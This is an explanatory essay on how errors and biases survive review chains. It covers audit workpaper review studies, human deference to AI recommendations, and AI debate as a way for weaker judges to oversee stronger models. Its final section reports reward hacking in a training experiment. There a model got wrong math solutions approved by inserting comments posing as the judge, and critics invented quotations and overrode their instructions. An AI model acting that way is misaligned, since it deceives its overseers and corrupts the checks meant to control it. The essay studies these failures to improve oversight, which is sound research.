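If 6 of the 10 points come from overstatement and 4 from omission, a reviewer with *k* = 0.6 leaves 6.4 points. A reviewer who ignores the preparer's conclusion and works only from the recorded evidence still leaves the 4 points from omission. Reading the file personally doesn't help the partner, because that evidence has also passed through the chain and doesn't count towards *h*. The partner would have to talk to the customer or send someone back to the original records.

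Managers' one defense is to know what a complete file looks like. If every file on a large debt should contain the customer's latest accounts, their absence is obvious. This works for evidence that managers expect to see, but not for a remark that a warehouse worker made in passing. A person who reads an AI agent's summary of its own work similarly depends on a selected record.

### When the file contradicts the conclusion

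Reviewers can be very good at correcting overstatement. In *How Audit Reviewers Respond to an Audit Preparer's Affective Bias*, Frank and Hoffman (2015) gave managers a preparer's judgment that looked inconsistent with the working papers. The 119 managers came from two Big Four accounting firms and averaged over nine years of experience. Their client made electronic components, and its main competitor had a prototype that might be better and would sell for about 20% less. The managers had to decide how much to write down the client's inventory (cut its stated value).

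Half of the managers read that the preparer had proposed no write-down, and the other half read that the proposal was $1.2 million. Within each group, half also learned how the preparer felt about the client's controller, who runs its accounting. The preparer who proposed no write-down had worked with the controller at another company and really liked him. The one who proposed $1.2 million had found him arrogant and extremely unpleasant. The American Accounting Association's summary, *Audit reviews aren't as effective as generally thought*, gives the average write-downs the managers recommended.

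| Preparer's proposal | Manager not told of the preparer's feelings | Manager told |
|---|---|---|
| No write-down | $119,200 | $42,000 |
| $1.2 million | $183,103 | $357,333 |
| Difference | $63,903 | $315,333 |
| Difference as a share of $1.2 million | 5% | 26% |

The managers in each column had the same evidence, so the difference between the rows shows how much of the preparer's proposal survived the review. Managers who knew nothing about the preparer's feelings let through about 5% of it, a correction rate of 0.95. Managers with good reason to suspect bias let through 26%.

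In the coin-jar and house-price experiments, people who learned of a bias discounted the advice by more, though not by enough. These managers discounted it by less. Ignorance of the bias doesn't explain this, since 38 of 40 experienced auditors in a supplementary experiment thought that a preparer's feelings might distort the judgment, and 27 put the chance at 50% or higher. Frank and Hoffman suggest an *ironic rebound*, in which trying to ignore something keeps it in mind, as happens with jurors told to disregard a piece of evidence. They also suspect that managers pick up some of the preparer's liking or dislike. Alternatively, the managers may have taken the remarks as information about the client, although the researchers tried to prevent this by setting the earlier relationship at a different company, and the managers said afterwards that they thought the client's staff relatively competent.

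Other reviewers did discount a source that looked unreliable. Tan and Yip-Ow (2001), in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions Documented in Audit Workpapers?*, had auditors review a memo on whether a major customer would pay its debt. Some read a neutral memo, and others read one that emphasized the evidence for the preparer's conclusion and played down the rest, which auditing researchers call *stylization*. The reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was stylized. They could see in the memo itself which evidence the preparer was pushing, whereas Frank and Hoffman's managers knew only a fact about the preparer's feelings. That may be why one warning helped and the other did harm, though no experiment has compared them directly. Reviewers would see no such sign if the preparer left out the bad news and described the rest in an even tone.

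Auditors may also underestimate how often their own staff do this. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found strong evidence that auditors stylize their papers for the people above them, but they were less aware that preparers did the same to them. Expecting stylization doesn't always help, either. In *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, Tan and Trotman (2003) looked at how well reviewers found errors in conclusions and documentation. Reviewers' expectations about what a preparer was likely to polish sometimes helped them find errors and sometimes got in the way, depending on how sensitive the reviewer was to stylization.

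The correction rate can also depend on whose name is on the memo. In *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?*, Tan and Jamal (2001) studied real teams in which each manager rated memos by two seniors, one whom the firm considered outstanding and one whom it considered average, first with the names on the memos and later without. Managers whom the firm considered average preferred the outstanding senior's memos only when they could see the names, so they seem to have been rewarding reputation. Outstanding managers showed no such preference. Tan and Jamal measured ratings of the memos, not decisions about a client, so it is only an inference that errors by a trusted senior get through more easily.

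### How evidence gets left out

A preparer can omit evidence without meaning to. In *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task*, Ricchiute (1998) studied how auditors decide whether there is substantial doubt that a client can stay in business. A senior makes an initial decision and then documents the evidence, and a partner makes the final decision from the senior's file. Ricchiute found that the seniors' initial decisions biased which evidence they recognized afterwards, and that the order in which they arranged the evidence affected the partners' decisions.

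This audit experiment is the closest to the whole chain, although it has no manager between the seniors and the partners. Its two results concern different kinds of bias. The order of the evidence swayed the partners even though they could see it and could in principle have allowed for it. A partner has no way to see what a senior failed to recognize. The seniors' memory bias would do more damage if it led them to leave out the evidence against their first decision, which seems likely, but these results don't show it.

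Seniors may also give too much weight to the evidence they worked on themselves. Rau and Moser (1999), in *Does performing other audit tasks affect going-concern judgments?*, found that when seniors later judged whether a client would survive, they gave more weight to evidence from tasks they had performed than to evidence from tasks done by others. Across many audits this might be closer to noise than to directional bias, since some seniors will have worked on the encouraging parts and others on the worrying ones. It would become directional if firms regularly gave seniors the same kind of task.

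Duh, Chang and Chen point out that auditors' assessment of a client's internal controls (its safeguards against error and fraud) determines how much testing they do later. An assessment that is too generous therefore leads auditors to skip tests that might have contradicted it. Duh, Chang and Chen also raise the possibility that auditors conform to their reviewers' preferences when they make this assessment. If so, a reviewer who trusts the client could influence what goes into the file before the review begins, and even a manager who went back to the staff's notes would find no results from the skipped tests.

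Pressure from a senior doesn't always keep bad news out of the audit file. In *Staff auditor reporting decisions under time deadline pressure*, 67 accounting students acted as staff auditors and decided whether to report information about an issue of debatable importance. Most reported it, whatever their senior preferred and however tight the deadline. They seem to have done so partly out of concern for audit quality and partly to avoid being responsible for the decision. The result offers some reassurance about deliberate suppression, although the students had no careers at stake. It has little bearing on evidence that a preparer has forgotten or never collected, because the students already had the information.

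Reviewers can also fail to notice that a file is poor. In *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*, Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2007) matched preparers with reviewers and compared in-person reviews with remote reviews of electronic files. Preparers who expected a remote review generally produced poorer documentation. Their reviewers didn't recognize this, couldn't make up for it, and made worse judgments as a result. The researchers traced the effect on judgments to the gap between how good the documentation was and how good the reviewers thought it was.

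### Fuller files and rosier ratings

The obvious remedy for omission is to make preparers write more down. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003) tested something like this in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees and Reviewers*, using a case based on a real client that had suffered a fraud. Auditors judged whether the client's *control environment*, the attitudes and arrangements meant to keep its people honest, was likely to prevent fraud. Some wrote a *supporting* memo, which gave the evidence for their conclusion. Others wrote a *balanced* memo, which gave the important evidence on both sides, or a *component* memo, which gave both sides for each part of the control environment in turn. Those who wrote component memos were the most confident that the client could prevent fraud, and the type of memo also affected the reviewers' judgments.

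A later experiment shows how much the reviewers corrected. In *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability to Identify Control Weaknesses*, Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis updated the case and paired 54 preparers, mostly seniors, with 54 reviewers, mostly managers. Both groups rated four features of the client that experts had identified as serious weaknesses. The scale ran from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely), so a high rating was a mistake.

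| Type of memo | Items recorded | Positive items | Preparers' rating | Reviewers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 21.0 | 7.9 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
| Balanced | 27.9 | 14.6 | 3.94 | 3.92 |
| Component | 51.9 | 33.4 | 5.61 | 4.60 |

The component files included about 18 items that were not positive, compared with about 13 in each of the other groups. But they also included far more positive items, because even a troubled client has more strengths than weaknesses. The preparers seem to have given each weakness less weight as the list grew, so a file can mislead the person who prepared it even when it includes the damaging evidence.

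Compared with the other two groups, the component preparers' ratings were about 1.7 points too favorable and their reviewers' about 0.6, so review removed a little over 60% of the extra bias. But the other preparers also missed the experts' ratings, by an average of 1.6 or 1.7 points. The component preparers missed them by an average of 2.89 points, so their total bias was at most 2.89 points. Their reviewers lowered the ratings by 1.01 points, which is at least 35% of that total.

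Experience made a large difference. Among the reviewers of component files, the half with more experience of this kind of review gave an average rating of 3.79, about the same as reviewers in the other groups. The less experienced half gave an average of 5.03, so more than 60% of the extra bias remained. These figures are rough because this condition had only 18 reviewers, who rated their own experience.

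All the reviewers also had the full set of 126 items, so they could see what the preparer had left out. A manager who had only the file would probably have corrected less.

US rules already try to deal with omission. Under Auditing Standard No. 3, which the audit regulator issued in 2004, the file should include relevant information that is inconsistent with the auditor's conclusions. A preparer who deliberately leaves out contrary evidence therefore breaks the rule. But preparers can only record the contrary evidence they recognize, and Ricchiute's seniors became worse at recognizing it once they had made up their minds.

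## Human reviewers who see the AI's answer first

Someone who reviews an AI system's answer starts with a conclusion, as Ricchiute's seniors did, but here the AI supplied it. Several recent experiments measure how much of the AI's error the reviewer removes.

### Hiring recommendations with a racial lean

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people in the United States screen job applicants. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three men to interview. Four of the men had equally good résumés. Two of these four were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth man was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which someone chose him. In every remaining trial, the participant therefore chose two men of one race and one of the other, and a fair screener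 would choose two White men about half the time.

Participants reviewed candidates for the first job without AI. For the other three jobs, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Neutral recommendations named one candidate of each race, and severe ones named both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The moderate ones were about as biased as three real language models had been in an earlier test. The bias matched American stereotypes about race and status for some participants and was reversed for others. The table gives the estimates from the researchers' statistical model for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner.

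| AI recommendations | AI favored White candidates | Participants favored White candidates | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | – |
| Moderate, toward White | 74% | 75% | about 0 |
| Moderate, toward non-White | 26% | 25% | about 0 |
| Severe, toward White | 100% | 90% | 0.19 |
| Severe, toward non-White | 0% | 9% | 0.19 |

An even split is the unbiased baseline for the correction rates. A severely biased recommendation was 50 points from even, and participants ended up about 40 points away. For low-status jobs, they corrected severe bias slightly more, at rates of 0.28 and 0.30.

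In the University of Washington's November 2025 summary, Wilson says that people accepted the AI's bias unless it was obvious. That fits the table, but each participant saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations, and nobody could detect a 74% lean from a single case. A recruiter who used the same system for a year would be more likely to notice it, though probably only by counting its recommendations.

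The audit managers who knew nothing about the preparer's feelings had a correction rate of 0.95, but the file they reviewed contradicted the preparer's conclusion. Nothing in the résumés contradicted the AI's recommendation, because the four candidates were equally good. The low correction rates may therefore reflect how people break ties as much as how they handle errors. The AI never recommended the unqualified man, so the experiment can't show how often people would have rejected a clearly bad recommendation.

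A low opinion of the AI did little to protect people from its bias. Severe bias toward non-White candidates still made people who called the AI's recommendations poor about 45% less likely to favor White candidates for high-status jobs. People who said the recommendations were unimportant barely changed their choices when the severe bias matched stereotypes, but changed them by 49% on average when it contradicted them. Both findings come from an exploratory analysis.

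### Checking an AI that is right three times out of four

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with people who were looking for mistakes, unlike the hiring participants, and who knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, and then answered again. When the researchers had asked the AI the questions directly, it answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Half of the participants also read an argument by the AI for each answer before the conversation.

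Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, still below the AI's own 75%. Accuracy was 73% among those who had read both arguments and 69% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the AI had got wrong. They answered 72 of these correctly, or 37.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The overall figures imply that they answered about 82% correctly when the AI had been right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation, and in another dozen the participant found nothing useful, misclicked, or had another source for the answer. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of the AI's errors, in which questioning the AI exposed the error, because participants either drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from its replies.

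The second experiment was longer and better paid, since people may not do their best work when answering four questions in an online session. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read an answer by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without other AI tools. One group also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

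The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer got 73%. Seeing the AI's answer first made no visible difference to average accuracy, though ten people is a very small comparison group.

Scores varied less among people who saw the AI's answer without the list than among unassisted people. The ten unassisted people's scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers. In the group that saw the AI's answer without the list, the standard deviation was only 4 points. If each person in that group had had an independent 74% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6. The narrower spread suggests that they were getting the same questions wrong, presumably the ones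 GPT-4 got wrong. Because their errors were correlated, a second reviewer of the same kind would have added little.

People's own research also raised their confidence in the AI's answer when it was wrong, although by less than when it was right. One participant quoted in the conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took that as a reason to believe it. GPT-4 also listed things to check, but for the questions it had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

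### Why a better assistant's errors are harder to catch

Some of this deference is reasonable. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a reviewer's own research points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the AI. Only the AI is right in 22.5% of cases, and only the reviewer is right in 17.5%. They therefore disagree in 40% of cases, and the AI is right in 56% of those disagreements. A reviewer who wants the highest score should side with the AI every time, and will then correct none of its errors.

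A reviewer who overrules the AI will be right more often than not only if their evidence is more reliable than the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time, research that is right 90% of the time is not enough. A better AI makes fewer errors, but a reviewer whose ability stays the same corrects a smaller share of them.

Reporting the disagreement would be more useful than resolving it. In this example, the disputed cases make up 40% of the total but contain 70% of the AI's errors, so a final judge with better evidence could focus on them.

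Real reviewers are in a worse position because their evidence is not independent of the AI's. Questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. A wrong answer can also consist mostly of correct statements. GPT-4's answers to the Lojban questions went through the sentence phrase by phrase, and one wrong phrase is enough to make a translation wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any part of the answer.

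Recchia and colleagues also offer an explanation for a more encouraging result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. In the transcripts from that study, Recchia's team found that conversations about factual questions were longer when they ended in a wrong answer, averaging 5.6 turns compared with 4.5. They think that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that works only as long as people know things the model doesn't. Harder questions would also lead to longer conversations, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

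### Evidence with and without a verdict

Shah and colleagues warn that people might always defer to an assistant that gives a persuasive explanation, which would cancel the benefit of involving a human. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the effect of hiding the assistant's opinion. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The assistant, a second AI, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict, and the researchers could choose which of these parts a rater saw.

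The comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the checking AI was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

| What the rater saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

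(The last figure follows from the others in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's verdict agreed with it much more often when it was right but caught its errors much less often. These effects nearly cancelled, so overall accuracy barely changed despite the large loss in error-catching. Raters who saw only the evidence gained 8 points when the AI was right and 2.5 points when it was wrong. The 2.5-point gain could be chance, so showing only the evidence appears not to harm correction but may not improve it.

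Which format gives higher overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the percentages in the table held for other sentences, showing the verdict would give higher accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, raters would score about 84% with the verdict and 79% without it, but they would miss 55% of the AI's errors with the verdict and 36% without it. A company that chose its review tool by average accuracy would then pick the one that let more of the AI's errors through. The percentages probably wouldn't be exactly the same for other sentences, but Jain and colleagues found that some of the more directive formats did better on sentences where the AI was confident.

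Combining people and AI worked best when they divided the sentences between them. Across all 1,918 sentences, the checking AI alone was right on 87.7%, and a majority vote of unassisted people was right on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and gave people the remaining 280 sentences. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the people also had the search results and quotations.

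Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone, although the more recent experiments showed no clear effect. Jain and colleagues note a similar result for CriticGPT, a 2024 AI model that looks for bugs in code. It outperformed individual humans, but a human working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

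If an AI is confidently biased, this division of labor leaves the bias uncorrected, because no human sees the sentences where the AI is confident. Judging from the figures, the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on those sentences. The best version of the procedure left about 168 errors, so roughly three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences no human had seen.

The benefit of assistance also faded as raters gained practice. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool improved from 75.1% to 82.7% over the full set. On the 280 difficult sentences, search results and quotations no longer helped raters, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made them significantly worse than no assistance. The checking AI was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far behind current models. A stronger model would probably choose better evidence, but raters would also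 have more reason to trust its verdict.

### Getting reviewers to correct more

Of the methods tested, showing people the case for both answers most clearly reduces deference. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, a conversation with the AI multiplied the odds people gave its answer by about 5 if they hadn't read the two arguments and by about 2.9 if they had. Those who had read them were more accurate when the AI was wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. But their calibration was worse, scoring 0.376 against the others' 0.329 on a measure where lower is better, because trusting a usually correct AI more strongly improves the average score.

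Jain and colleagues tried something similar, with two full AI outputs arguing for opposite ratings. Raters reached only 64.9% on the 280 sentences, slightly below the unassisted group, though the difference could be chance. They had twice as much text to read as in the next longest format and may have ignored it. (Two AIs arguing before a judge is a larger subject of its own.)

Paying raters for accuracy has mostly had disappointing results. In a study by Jain and colleagues, a bonus worth an hour's pay raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI had got wrong, but it did not stop raters who saw the AI's verdict from over-relying on that verdict. Recchia and colleagues found no effect of a bonus in their first experiment.

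In a much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) also found no consistent effect of money. Its 2,784 participants checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. A company that asks reviewers to justify every change to an AI's output may therefore be lowering its correction rate, unless accepting an answer takes as much work as rejecting it.

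Participants' attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than anything else. Skeptics caught errors more reliably. Their skepticism could also have led them to change correct suggestions (*overcorrection*), but they were more accurate overall, so any such losses were smaller than the gains. In the hiring study, people who thought poorly of the AI still followed it. The results may differ because reviewers can check an emissions figure against the table in front of them, but have nothing to check a biased shortlist of equal candidates against.

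Wilson and colleagues had participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status, like those used in some workplace bias trainings. When participants took it before screening applicants, they chose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. The University of Washington describes this as a 13% drop in bias, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The change was also in which candidates people chose for high- and low-status jobs, not in how closely they followed the AI. If the AI had favored candidates who went against stereotypes, the test might have led people to choose those candidates more often.

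A common recommendation is to ask reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the AI's, and this seems to preserve some independence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment, saw an AI's advice and then made another assessment. On average, they moved about half of the way toward the AI's advice, and somewhat further under time pressure. In the chain model, this corresponds to a *k* of about 0.49 if their first assessments were unbiased. But Recchia and colleagues' participants also committed to an estimate first and still became more confident in wrong answers. Committing first may help little when the reviewer's estimate is barely better than a guess.

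### When the reviewed answers become the yardstick

Almost all of these experiments end with the reviewer's decision. Nobody passed the screeners' shortlists to a hiring manager, or the raters' verdicts to someone who had to act on them, so the experiments didn't measure whether a final judge would have caught what the reviewer missed or checked less carefully because a human had already reviewed it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) went further and used the reviewed answers to grade the AI.

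The 410 participants labeled quotations with themes from a fixed list. The main set of quotations came from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labeled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. When people worked without assistance, the majority agreed with 40% of the themes GPT-4 proposed. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions before deciding, agreement rose to between 81% and 87%, and telling them the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The suggestions did not save time, but they made people more confident in their work.

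Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of labels, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missing themes. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Its output was the same in both cases, so about 60% of its apparent shortfall from a perfect score disappeared because the labelers had seen its answers.

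Choosing themes is partly a matter of opinion, and unassisted people often disagreed with each other, so some of the shift toward GPT-4's choices may have been improvement. The shift would still change an analyst's conclusions. Unassisted people found only four quotations in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive. With GPT-4's suggestions, the count was 19, which tied it for second most common.

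A final judge who used such labels to test the chain would have the same problem. If the person doing the direct checks has seen the AI's answer and moved most of the way toward it, the measured gap shrinks even though the bias hasn't changed, and more checks of the same kind make the judge more confident in the wrong figure. Using another AI's labels as the standard could also make the first AI look more accurate than it is. Llama, which comes from a different company than GPT-4, scored 0.44 against labels from unassisted people but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels.

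## Debate: whether an opposing AI cancels the reporter's bias

Audit managers and résumé screeners are supposed to be neutral, but a report can also be checked by an opponent who gains by attacking it. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either of them. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues alone for one answer and the judge may question it. They normally assign the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it is right 50% of the time.

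### Cancelling a bias and refuting an error

The code deserves a rating of 60, but the agent that wrote it rates it 70, and an opponent who wants it rejected rates it 54. A judge who averages the two ratings gets 62, so biases of +10 and −6 leave a bias of +2. In the chain model, the opponent is a reviewer with *c* = −6. If the judge gives the opponent a weight of *k*, the leftover bias is 10 − 16*k*. This is zero when *k* = 0.625, but the judge would have to know both biases to choose that weight. A judge who finds the agent more convincing and gives the opponent a weight of only 0.25 ends up 6 points too high.

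Averaging two opposing arguments doesn't help answer a yes-or-no question. If one AI argues for shipping the code and the other against it, a judge who gives them equal weight has no directional bias but does no better than chance. The judge can do better only if the true answer is easier to defend than the false one. Irving and his coauthors expected this to hold as long as it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Most debate experiments measure accuracy, so they test how well opponents refute errors more than how well opposite biases cancel.

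### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as stand-ins for capable AIs. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge hadn't, and debaters could show the judge short, verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, even though the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges' accuracy did not differ between debate and consultancy.

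In 52% of the judges' errors under human consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A debater who has read the same story can quote the missing passage, so debate can correct omissions that an audit manager with only the file can't correct.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again hiding the story from the judge. With the most persuasive debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% under consultancy and 60% with no help. The corresponding figures for AI judges were 76%, 54% and 48%.

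The consultancy figures also measure how well the judges could tell right consultants from wrong ones. If a judge agrees with a right consultant at rate *p* and with a wrong one at rate *q*, accuracy is 50% plus half of *p* − *q*. The AI judges' accuracy was 54%, so they agreed with right consultants only 8 percentage points more often than with wrong ones. For the human judges, the gap was 56 points.

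Khan and colleagues made their AIs more persuasive by having each one write up to 16 versions of an argument and using another model to pick the most convincing. In consultancy, where a single AI argues unopposed, this helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one, and judges became less accurate. In debate, it helped the side with the correct answer more, and judges became more accurate. The setup may have favored the correct side, though, because a tool marked which quotations really came from the story, judges were told to trust only those, and a correct answer usually has more passages to quote.

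### When the judge can see the evidence

It is harder for debate to help a judge who already has all the evidence. Zachary Kenton and others tested debate in this setting in 2024, with weak AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic tasks. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks than in the hidden-story experiments, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

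Elasky and colleagues used newer models on programming problems and grid puzzles. One AI proposed an answer, a critic examined it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Neither AI had to defend a position it thought was false, so the critic could agree with the proposer. A judge who approves nearly everything can still have high accuracy, so the researchers scored the judges with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect answers.

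Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash. It made no detectable difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as under consultancy. Few other debate results show the direction of the errors. Consultancy made judges more likely to agree with the proposer whether or not it was right, and the critic removed part of that bias.

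When these critics made mistakes, they mostly approved answers they should have rejected, so they were biased in the same direction as the proposer, but less strongly. The improvement came from better checking. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized its objections. In the verdicts reviewed, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own check of the answer 67% to 82% of the time under consultancy, but only 16% to 31% of the time when there was a critic. This resembles how a weak review does harm, by leading the judge to give less weight to its own evidence, although here the judge's score didn't fall.

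Removing the rebuttals changed almost nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant to use the same amount of computation as a critic did not provide as much benefit as a critic.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. The debaters had more general knowledge than the judge but no documents that the judge lacked. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

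| Experiment | Judges | Hidden from the judge | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Story | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Story | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | Story | 76% | 54% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Nothing | 41% before, 58% after | 51% before, 49% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Nothing | 85% before, 79% after | 84% before, 77% after |

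People improved significantly with debate but not with consultancy. However, the debate group started about ten points lower and had more room to improve. With 80 to 90 people in each group, the nine-point gap between their final scores could also be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where human judges gained 6.9 points from debate and lost 1.3 from consultancy.

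Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both debate and consultancy, though only the drop under consultancy was statistically significant. Results varied among other AI judges. With debate, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72% to 48% for Gemma 3, a much smaller model.

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges a true or false belief about the general subject before the debate. Debate raised the accuracy of Sonnet 4 judges with a true belief from 91% to 93% and lowered that of judges with a false belief from 13% to 8%. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% for judges with a true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% for those with a false one. A lone consultant pulled the judge toward the answer it argued for. With two opposed debaters, the pulls seem to have roughly cancelled, and the judge fell back on what it already believed. The chain model assumed that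 the judge's own evidence was unbiased. When it isn't, cancelling the reporter's bias can leave the verdict dependent on the judge's own bias. Not every model followed this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 4% to 20% after a debate.

### Judges who favor a style or a position

Debaters can also win with tricks unrelated to the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Both debaters had the full story, but the judges knew only what the debaters told them. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer or to include jargon, logical fallacies or an early anchor (a first impression that later evidence should have changed).

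Compared with a neutral debate, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Moving the tricks from one side to the other would change verdicts by about twice as much, or 17 points. None of the four tricks had a significant effect alone. The 8.6-point estimate may be high for ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had backfired on none.

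The effects might cancel if both debaters used the same tricks equally well, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that. Noticing the bias seemed to help, since people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, only 30% of participants identified it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but it could also come from differences between the stories. There were only four stories, and the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem with their AI judges, which judged every debate twice, once in each order.

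### Opponents who learn to overcorrect

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train AIs, and training can change how biased the opponent is. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the version without an opponent, the model earned a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. It soon learned to get incorrect solutions accepted, for example by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge, and the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell.

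In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, whose reward rose as the judge accepted the solution less often. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key, and it didn't collapse afterward. This stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

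But this worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Even with the limit, critics that often conceded at the start of training rarely did so by the end. Some had been instructed to confirm correct solutions, but training on the reward overrode those instructions. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again.

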